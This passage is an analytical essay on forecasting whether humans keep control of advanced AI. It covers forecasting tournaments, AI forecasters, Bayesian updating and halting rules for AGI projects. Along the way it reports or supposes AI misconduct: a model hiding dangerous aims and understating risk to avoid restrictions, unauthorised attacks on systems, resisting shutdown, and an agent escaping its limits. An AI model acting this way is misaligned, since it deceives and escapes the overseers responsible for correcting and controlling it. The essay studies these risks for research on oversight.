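If the four results were independent, multiplying the superforecasters' probabilities would give about 1 in 32,000, and multiplying the experts' would give 1 in 500. But faster progress in language models raised all four results together, so the forecasts look more like one large mistake than four. The forecasters expected cheaper green hydrogen and far more capture of carbon dioxide from the air than actually occurred, so they weren't simply pessimistic about technology.

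Over all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were almost equally accurate, and both did much better than educated members of the public. Individual forecasters were no more accurate than two simple rules, predicting that nothing changes and predicting that the current trend continues. These rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen. Applying the no-change rule would also mean predicting that superintelligence will never be built and AI will never kill anyone, so its success is no reason to trust it here. Taking the median of many forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation.

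LEAP's experts have since repeated the mistake. At the end of 2025, their median forecast for the best score on a hard programming benchmark was 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. A reader added that GPT-5.2 had solved five problems in a set of only 15, and that earlier models had already solved three between them. The forecast was still wrong, but the jump in ability may have been smaller than the scores suggest.

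Alexander (2026) argues in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI is an anomaly because forecasting methods that work everywhere else seem to fail there. In the summer of 2026, the best human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of a set of famous mathematics problems, within the year. Some of the experts he spoke to disagree that AI is an anomaly. Anyone who collects failed forecasts after the event will find plenty, and a fair test would need all the forecasts about AI, including forgotten ones. The tournament comes closer to such a test because its organisers chose the questions in 2022, and all four errors there were in the same direction.

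A forecaster can correct for this habit by giving rapid progress more weight. In the two-scenario calculation above, raising its chance from 25% to 60% would increase the risk of catastrophe by 2050 from 2% to 3.4%. People who underestimate AI's abilities don't necessarily underestimate its dangers by the same factor, because safety methods may also be improving faster than they expect.

The tournament's analysts divided the participants into quarters by their accuracy on the 38 questions and found no significant correlation between accuracy and any of the long-run risk estimates. This is only weak evidence that the two are unrelated, because most of the questions had nothing to do with AI and the participants' scores were too similar to show much difference in skill. Other ways of choosing whom to trust give contradictory results. The experts gave the four AI results higher probabilities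 than the superforecasters did and also gave higher risk estimates, while the best reciprocal scorers gave lower risk estimates.

The tournament's next questions resolve in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters put the probability at 1% and the experts at 9%.

### AI models as forecasters

AIRO makes sense only if AI models forecast well. The main evidence is ForecastBench, a benchmark the institute runs. Half its questions come from regularly published data, such as share prices, and half from prediction markets and forecasting sites. When Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger updated the benchmark in October 2025 (*How well can large language models predict the future?*), superforecasters still led. GPT-4.5, the best model tested, had a Brier score of 0.101, compared with 0.081 for the superforecasters.

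By July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute thought AI models had likely caught up with superforecasters. Its *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that the leading system came from a company called Cassi AI. The system breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for current information and combines the forecasts of several models. If it were exactly as accurate as superforecasters, chance alone would produce a gap as large as the observed one 41% of the time. This doesn't prove that the two are equally accurate, but the institute describes the results as more consistent with parity than with an AI lead.

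This was earlier than most people expected. In a LEAP survey published in February 2026, the median superforecaster predicted that AI would beat the superforecasters' ForecastBench score by 2028, and the median expert said 2030. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* points out that many of them doubted what such a result would mean. Good Judgment has an interest in the answer because it sells superforecasters' work, but its objections are specific. The human forecasts date from 2024, and the institute has to adjust the scores statistically because the AI models answer different, later questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* adds that those superforecasters worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts, although teams that discuss and revise their forecasts do better.

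A more serious worry is that forecasters may copy market prices. ForecastBench gives its entrants the current market price for market questions, and GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it saw. *The copier line* (Dominus, 2026) examined the 527 forecasters that ForecastBench had tested by August 11. Of those with enough resolved market questions, 442 did worse than the price they had been given, and none reliably beat it after a correction for the number of tests. The correction matters because, at the usual 5% threshold, about 26 of 527 entrants with no skill would appear to beat the price by chance. Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came closest to reliably beating it.

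A system that copies good prediction-market prices can look as skilled as the traders who set them. Superintelligence has no well-informed market price to copy, only surveys like the ones above and a few small play-money markets.

Contests without a frozen human score give mixed results. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a summary of eleven analyses by Metaculus, reports that its professional forecasters beat teams of the best bots in all four quarterly comparisons. The last of these covered the second quarter of 2025, so they provide little evidence about the newest models. The summary also reports that the professionals still led every individual bot in May 2026. By August, AI agents held five of the top ten places in the Metaculus Cup, including first, according to *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026). A year earlier, de Neufville had written that language models couldn't compete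 with the best people. He now works with an AI forecasting company, and he compares the Cup to an exhibition match.

Most forecasts about control are conditional, such as the chance that people keep control if superintelligence arrives by 2035, and these contests hardly test conditional forecasting. Alexander reports that when the institute tested AI models about a year ago, the models did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones and seemed not to fully understand the concept. The experts he consulted expect gradual improvement and think the models are still behind the best superforecasters. The institute is preparing a new benchmark to measure this.

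Some of AIRO's own forecasts are conditional. Each model estimated the probability of an AI catastrophe by 2030 with and without assuming that the top score on Epoch's index in March 2027 would be at the 75th percentile of that model's forecast. The assumption raised the estimate by a median factor of 1.42 across models. Nobody yet knows how reliable such factors are.

Decisions need causal forecasts, which are harder still to make. A government considering a delay wants to know whether the delay itself would reduce the risk. Futures with a delay may be safer only because the governments that delayed also regulated well. A forecaster can try to separate the two effects by splitting the future into branches, with and without good regulation, and comparing the effect of a delay within each. Ten yes-or-no factors make 2<sup>10</sup>, or 1,024, branches. No human panel would make forecasts for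 all of them, but an AI model could do it cheaply. To test such forecasts, the institute is using Freeciv, a computer strategy game. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing, play it many times and compare the actual effect with the forecast. The results will show whether models can handle causal questions, but they won't show whether the models' forecasts about AI are right, because researchers can't rerun history.

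### Asking AI models about the risks of AI

Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 models from 33 developers AI Impacts' question about how likely AI is to cause human extinction or disempowerment. Each model answered five times at every reasoning level it offers. The median estimate was 10.0%. The middle 90% of models gave estimates between 3.5% and 15.8%, compared with 0% to 70% for the 1,321 researchers who answered the same question in 2023. In 88% of answers, the models named loss of control as the most likely cause, ahead of competitive pressure, accidents in organisations and deliberate misuse.

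The models' close agreement near 10% is weaker evidence than the same agreement among 241 people who had studied the question separately. The models learned from much the same text, including the published surveys, and 18% of their explanations referred to surveys, experts or forecasters. If the errors of any two models had a correlation of 0.9, averaging n models would reduce the error only as much as averaging n / (1 + 0.9(n − 1)) independent ones, which is about 1.1 for 241 models. Kauk concludes that the answers are probably an average of what people have written, shaped by the developers' training.

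Two results are harder to explain as simple copying. More expensive models, which tend to be more capable, gave higher risk estimates. For a typical model, the estimate rose from 7.0% at $0.03 per million input tokens to 13.2% at $16. Longer reasoning left the estimate almost unchanged but raised the upper end of the models' uncertainty range by 2.7 percentage points. Perhaps better models identify more of the danger. They may also have learned from more of the writing by people who worry about it, and price is an imperfect guide to capability. Newer models didn't give higher estimates than older ones, which is weak evidence against the first explanation.

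Kauk suggests training a model without any published estimates to see whether it still answers about 10%, which could show whether such answers come from understanding or repetition. Until someone does this, a forecaster who already uses the human surveys should give the models' agreement almost no extra weight, or she will count the same opinions twice.

AIRO's models forecast many outcomes and deadlines and update their answers on current news, so they do more than repeat a familiar number. But they too have been exposed to the surveys, and taking their median can't correct a bias they share. They are made by the companies whose conduct they are forecasting, so they might all have learned to sound calm, or to sound concerned.

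A misaligned model would have reasons to mislead. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 20% chance that a model is hiding dangerous aims. She expects a model with such aims to call the risk negligible 90% of the time, to avoid restrictions, and an honest model to do so 60% of the time. If the model does call the risk negligible, she should raise her estimate from 20% to 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.48), or 27%. If the 90% and 60% were swapped, the same answer should lower her estimate to 14%, and she has no good way to find out which assumption is closer to the truth.

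She can at least check the models on forecasts that resolve soon. AIRO's models forecast a top score of 176 on Epoch's index on March 10, 2027, and the dashboard also covers cyberattacks and misalignment incidents, with thresholds far below the death of a tenth of humanity. A model with hidden aims could forecast all of these honestly and still mislead people about its intentions, so a good record would be better evidence that a model is skilled than that it is honest.

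## Revising the forecast as evidence arrives

When new evidence arrives, a forecaster should estimate how likely it was if control is going to fail and how likely it was if control is going to hold. The likelihood ratio is the first estimate divided by the second, and it determines how far she should move:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

Odds are a probability divided by its complement, so a 10% chance has odds of 0.1 / 0.9, or 0.111.

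Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 10% chance that control of the first superintelligence will fail. Testers then report that a new model attacked systems it had no permission to access. She thinks they would see something this alarming 80% of the time if control is going to fail, and 50% of the time if it isn't, because early models can behave badly even if control later succeeds. She multiplies her starting odds of 0.111 by 0.8 / 0.5, or 1.6, to get new odds of 0.178, which is a probability of about 15%.

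Now suppose instead that the model passed a demanding honesty test. She expects a pass 80% of the time if control will fail and 90% of the time if it won't. The two figures are close because a deceptive system would often pass too. The ratio is 0.89, so her forecast falls only to about 9%.

Before the forecaster sees a test result, she should write down how each possible result would change her forecast. She gives the honesty test an 89% chance of ending in a pass, which would lower her forecast from 10% to 9%, and an 11% chance of ending in a failure, which would raise it to 18%. Weighted by their chances, the two new forecasts average 10%, the same as her current one. If they didn't, she would be expecting to change her mind in a particular direction, and she should change it now. Someone who takes comfort from a pass but plans to explain away a failure is making this mistake.

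### Choosing what to watch

She can't follow everything, so she needs to know which results would change her forecast most. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) developed a way to identify such results. They interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters for about an hour each. Interviewees gave their probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, then named events that had at least a 10% chance of happening by a nearer date, such as 2030, and would change their extinction forecast a lot. They repeated this for later dates, which produced a tree of events with a probability of extinction at the end of each branch.

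The researchers turned these ideas into 75 questions with precise resolution rules. Eight superforecasters spent about a minute on each question, and the most promising questions went into a second survey that took about 20 minutes per question. Eleven experts who were worried about AI each answered a few of the questions.

The score for a question combines how far each answer would move a forecaster with how likely she thinks that answer is. If U is extinction and c is the event, the value of information is

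P(c) × D(P(U|c), P(U)) + P(not c) × D(P(U|not c), P(U))

D(q, p) measures how far a new probability q is from an old one p, and equals q log(q/p) + (1 − q) log((1 − q)/(1 − p)). McCaslin and colleagues divide the result by the value of learning for certain whether U will happen. The answer to a question that scores 5% therefore removes about a twentieth of the forecaster's uncertainty about U, on average.

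The table applies the score to the forecaster who starts at 10%. The shutdown figures are invented too.

| What she might see | Chance if control will fail | Chance if it will hold | Forecast if she sees it | Forecast if she doesn't | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testers report an unauthorised attack | 80% | 50% | 15% | 4% | 5.4% |
| A model passes the honesty test | 80% | 90% | 9% | 18% | 1.2% |
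| A model resists shutdown in real use | 30% | 10% | 25% | 8% | 4.1% |

Resistance to shutdown would change the forecaster's estimate the most, but she learns a little more on average from the report of an attack, because she is much less sure how it will turn out.

By this score, the superforecasters' best question for 2030 was whether AI systems would shut large numbers of people out of their bank accounts, elections, the internet, or certain housing and jobs. Its average score was 3.6%, but nearly all of that came from one person, who gave the event a 0.5% chance and would have raised the probability of extinction from 0.1% to 10% if it happened, for a score of 25%. A more robust choice was essentially the same as the Manifold question about developers shutting down a power-seeking AI system, and its average score was 1.6%.

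For 2030, the questions from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as popular questions on forecasting sites. The most informative popular question, at 0.28%, was whether OpenAI would announce that it had solved the core problems of aligning superintelligence.

The same event can also lead people to revise their forecasts in opposite directions. If no aligned AGI exists by 2070, the experts would raise their estimates of extinction by about half, while the superforecasters would lower theirs by about a fifth. The superforecasters may have reasoned that a world without aligned AGI probably has no AGI at all.

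These rankings come from very few people, and McCaslin and colleagues warn against relying on them. To save the experts' time, they asked colleagues who knew the experts' views to do the first round of sorting, but this didn't always work. One question from the bottom half of that round, included only as a check, came second among the experts' questions for 2030. The score also measures how much people say they would change their minds, and we will learn whether they do only as the questions resolve. Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) has opened four of the questions, with their conditional versions, to the public.

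### Two groups that wanted different evidence

The superforecasters in that study had just spent eight weeks arguing with people who disagreed with them. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people who were sceptical about AI risk, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 who were concerned about it. The concerned participants were all experts recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy or others in the effective altruism movement. The two groups read, argued online and on video calls, and looked for cruxes, which are questions whose answers would substantially change someone's forecast. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this and the median concerned participant spent 31.

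At the start, the median sceptic gave an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 a 0.10% chance, and the median concerned participant gave it 25%. At the end, the figures were 0.12% and 20%, and many participants said the arguments weren't why they had changed their forecasts. Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the gap, since each group could summarise the other's case well.

Questions about the next few years also explain little of the disagreement. One of the best cruxes was whether METR or a similar group would find by 2030 that AI had dangerous capabilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. On average, participants expected the answer to close about 5% of the gap, or 1.2 percentage points out of 22.7 for the median pair. The institute notes that this is partly a matter of logic, because if people could foresee how one question would settle most of their disagreement,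 they would already disagree less.

The questions that the concerned group found most informative were mostly about alignment and alignment research. Sceptics cared more about lethal technologies and whether AI systems would actually seek power in harmful ways. Seeing AI systems do so could persuade them where theoretical arguments had not. Better alignment research could therefore reassure the concerned group without changing the sceptics' views.

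Both groups thought there was about a 90% chance that AI would outperform people in nearly all economically relevant fields by 2100. But the median concerned participant expected that AI would replace humans in 2045 as the main force shaping the future, while the median sceptic expected this in 2450. The groups gave similar chances of a very bad outcome from AI over the next thousand years, 40% for the concerned group and 30% for the sceptics. This broad category included lasting misery as well as extinction.

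The concerned group's closing odds of 0.25 are about 200 times the sceptics' 0.0012. A sceptic would need 12 independent alarming results, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.6, to reach the concerned group's 20%. If both groups saw one such result and agreed on the ratio, the sceptics would go from 0.12% to 0.19% and the concerned group from 20% to 29%. The gap in percentage points would widen even though both groups had interpreted the evidence identically. Comparing their likelihood ratios is therefore a better way to tell whether two groups are responding to evidence than comparing their percentages.

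A reader of the institute's summary thought that the sceptics' refusal to change their minds was strong evidence, because an argument that fails to persuade people with excellent forecasting records probably isn't good enough. This is less convincing because superforecasters have so far underestimated AI. Another reader suggested that the concerned group relies on long arguments because it has to explain why the future will differ from the past, while sceptics can point to the past.

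One highly informative crux for both groups was whether their own peers would change their minds. Following peers is reasonable when they have evidence of their own. But if they are all following one another, one person's change of mind can spread through the group and look like many independent ones.

### An index instead of a probability

Conditional forecasts take a lot of work. Metaculus tried something quicker in a workshop at The Curve, a conference in November 2024. Participants imagined that AGI would arrive in 2030 and that they could ask an oracle three questions about the world just before then. They narrowed their suggestions to eight questions, and each participant divided ten points among them. The two that tied for first place were whether laws would require developers to follow their own safety policies, accept outside audits and be transparent, and whether there would be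 a public list of AI safety incidents.

The result is Metaculus' *AGI Readiness Index*, a weighted average of forecasts on the eight questions, on a scale from −100 to 100. The natural way to build such a scale is to score each question 100 × (2p − 1), where p is the probability of the answer that indicates readiness. With only two questions, one at 70% with a weight of 3 and one at 20% with a weight of 1, the scores are 40 and −60, and the index is (3 × 40 − 60) / 4, or 15. If the first question rises to 80%, the index rises to 30. (The values in the example chart that Metaculus published with its announcement are made up and say nothing about how ready anyone is.)

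Metaculus invites people to disagree with the weights, and says an index's weights can be completely "vibes-based". Workshop participants disagreed about how much the questions overlapped and what readiness meant. If one law requires both audits and incident reports, the index counts it twice. A weighted average also can't show that two things are useful only together. Audits do little good if the auditors can't detect deception, but forecasts of more audits would raise the index by the same amount either way.

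The top two questions are about practices, which are only indirectly related to the outcomes a forecaster of control cares about. A rise in the index is a reason to check which question caused it. To revise her probability of control, she would still need to estimate a likelihood ratio for that question, a step the index was designed to avoid.

### Published changes of mind

The largest recent revision by a well-known researcher was towards optimism. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports that in January 2026 David Dalrymple, a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his probability of human extinction by AI from 40–50% to 5–8%, even assuming no further progress on alignment.

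Going from 40% to 8% takes evidence that is about 8 times as likely if AI won't cause extinction as if it will, and going from 50% to 5% takes a ratio of 19. If his evidence had consisted of passed tests like the one at the start of this section, he would have needed 17 to 25 independent ones.

Dalrymple thinks current models are better aligned than he had expected, and he is hopeful about using AI to oversee stronger AI. Other optimists add that models absorb human values from their training text, and that capability has grown smoothly enough for developers to learn from their mistakes. Adrià Garriga-Alonso found these arguments so persuasive that he left his job in AI safety, seeing "no point" in more speculative alignment work.

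Suppose today's models had a 90% chance of behaving as well as they do if things are going to turn out well. A likelihood ratio between 8 and 19 then requires that they had only a 5% to 12% chance of doing so if things are going to turn out badly. Jan Leike and Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, and Ryan Greenblatt of the research group Redwood Research, give reasons to think the chance in the bad case is much higher. In their view, the hard part begins when models become smarter than the people overseeing them, which no one has tried yet. Leike calls the present work alignment "on easy mode". Even *Suppose AI assistants similar to Claude transform the economy. Now what?*, a LessWrong post that sees some cause for optimism, says its author trusts current models mostly because they could not seize power if they tried. If today's good behaviour had a 60% chance in the bad case, the ratio is 1.5, and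 someone who started with a 45% probability of a bad outcome should have ended at about 35%.

Dalrymple may have had other reasons that would justify a larger revision. In a later interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *Alignment with Awakening*, his estimate is 5%, and he discusses his turn towards moral realism, the view that some moral claims are objectively true. A philosophical argument can reasonably change a forecast, but nobody can check its likelihood ratio against events, so readers who don't accept the argument have no reason to revise their own forecasts as he did.

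Some of the disagreement is about people rather than models. Dickens (2026), in *Worlds where we solve AI alignment on purpose*, can't see how the probability of extinction could be below 25% on the current path, because civilisation isn't taking the problem seriously enough. Greenblatt believes the risk from misalignment could fall to 7% with enough political will and investment. Stuart Russell, a professor of AI, thinks safe AI is possible but that companies won't build it without regulation. A forecaster could accept all of Dalrymple's observations about models, agree that alignment looks easier, and still keep a high estimate of the risk because she doubts developers will do the work.

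Smaller revisions can be just as hard to justify. *my ai vibes are shifting*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, went from 5% to 1%, which takes a ratio of about 5. One listed reason was the cost of AI infrastructure, though the author admitted not having done the calculation. A commenter asked why the reasons added up to a change of that size. The author could have answered by giving each reason its own ratio. Five independent reasons with a ratio of 1.4 each would be enough, and readers could then dispute each one separately.

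Dalrymple's interview appeared before the attack on Hugging Face became public in July 2026, so his 5% isn't a response to it. No prominent researcher seems to have published comparable figures from before and after that summer's incidents. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all (if the worst fears come true)* (2026), published in September, includes an estimate of 10–25% from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. His estimate could change within that range without readers seeing it. The odds at 25% are three times those at 10%, so evidence with a likelihood ratio of 3 could move him from the bottom of the range to the top.

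The Conditional Trees survey gives a rough idea of how much some forecasters said they would change their estimates. The superforecasters would multiply theirs by an average of 2.4 if developers tried to disable a system because it was seeking power, and the experts would multiply theirs by 1.4. Those multipliers would raise the superforecasters' average estimate from 0.25% to 0.6% and the experts' from 17% to about 24%. OpenAI stopped a training run after an agent escaped its limits, but it is debatable whether that meets the question's conditions. Even if it does, the superforecasters' new estimate would still be below 1%.

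Public alarm grew much faster. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that a resignation post by Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic who accused the leading labs of "gambling with our lives", drew over 110 million views. The number of views should not affect a forecast, and the resignation should affect it only slightly. Coxon may know things that outsiders don't, but the labs employ so many people that someone would probably have left with such a warning in any case. Assuming the chance of that was 95% if control fails and 85% if it holds, the likelihood ratio is 1.12, and a 10% forecast that control fails should rise to 11%.

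### Letting a forecast trigger a decision

A developer or government can decide in advance what it will do if a forecast reaches a certain level. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) proposes this for a scenario in which the US government takes over AGI development. The project would keep estimating how hard alignment is and whether its researchers are on course to solve it before smarter-than-human systems arrive, and would be ready to halt if they aren't. Persistent trouble with deception, jailbreaks or cheating would count as evidence that alignment is hard, and methods that keep working as models grow would count as evidence that it is easier.

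Technical teams would report every quarter, whenever effective compute grew by a set amount, and whenever a model showed a listed capability. The threshold for a report would be well below the threshold for a halt, so leaders have time to react. A team separate from the people managing the risks would estimate the probability of catastrophe at each checkpoint. A board of technical experts would have binding power over training runs.

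As an invented example, the project might have to issue a report if the forecast reaches 12% and halt if it reaches 20%. One alarming result with a likelihood ratio of 1.6 would raise the forecast from 10% to 15%, and a second would raise it to 22% and stop the project. Passing two honesty tests would then lower it to 18%, below the halting threshold. A team eager to restart could run easy tests until the forecast fell far enough, so the rule should specify which tests count and set a lower threshold for restarting than for stopping. If the restart threshold were 10%, the team would need to pass eight tests.

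The forecast that triggers the halt has to be conditional on the project continuing. If everyone expects a halt at 20%, and expects it to work, an ordinary forecast of catastrophe may never get that high, because forecasters will already have allowed for the halt. The forecast also has to be steady enough to act on. If it came from a group as small as the one behind Metaculus's volatile forecast about alignment experts in 2029, the project might stop and start for no good reason.

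Hastings-Woodhouse also wants the project to produce a safety case at each checkpoint, and OpenAI called for safety cases in September 2026. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for the next step. It puts the burden of proof on the developer. Under the halting rule above, a project at 10% with no new evidence continues. If it had to show that the chance of losing control was below 1%, it could not proceed without evidence with a combined ratio of 11 in favour of safety. That would take 21 passes on the honesty test, even if the tests shared no flaws.

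Which rule is better depends on whether developers can recover from their mistakes. Leike expects them to improve their safeguards step by step as models improve, in which case developers following a halting rule can respond to failures as they happen. Hastings-Woodhouse doubts that this will work for systems more powerful than people, because losing control of one would be irreversible. The evidence meant to trigger the halt might then be the catastrophe itself. A halt also does less good if a rival carries on, so she recommends that, long before any forecast nears the threshold, the project prepare for diplomacy with other countries and develop ways to verify an agreement to limit AI.
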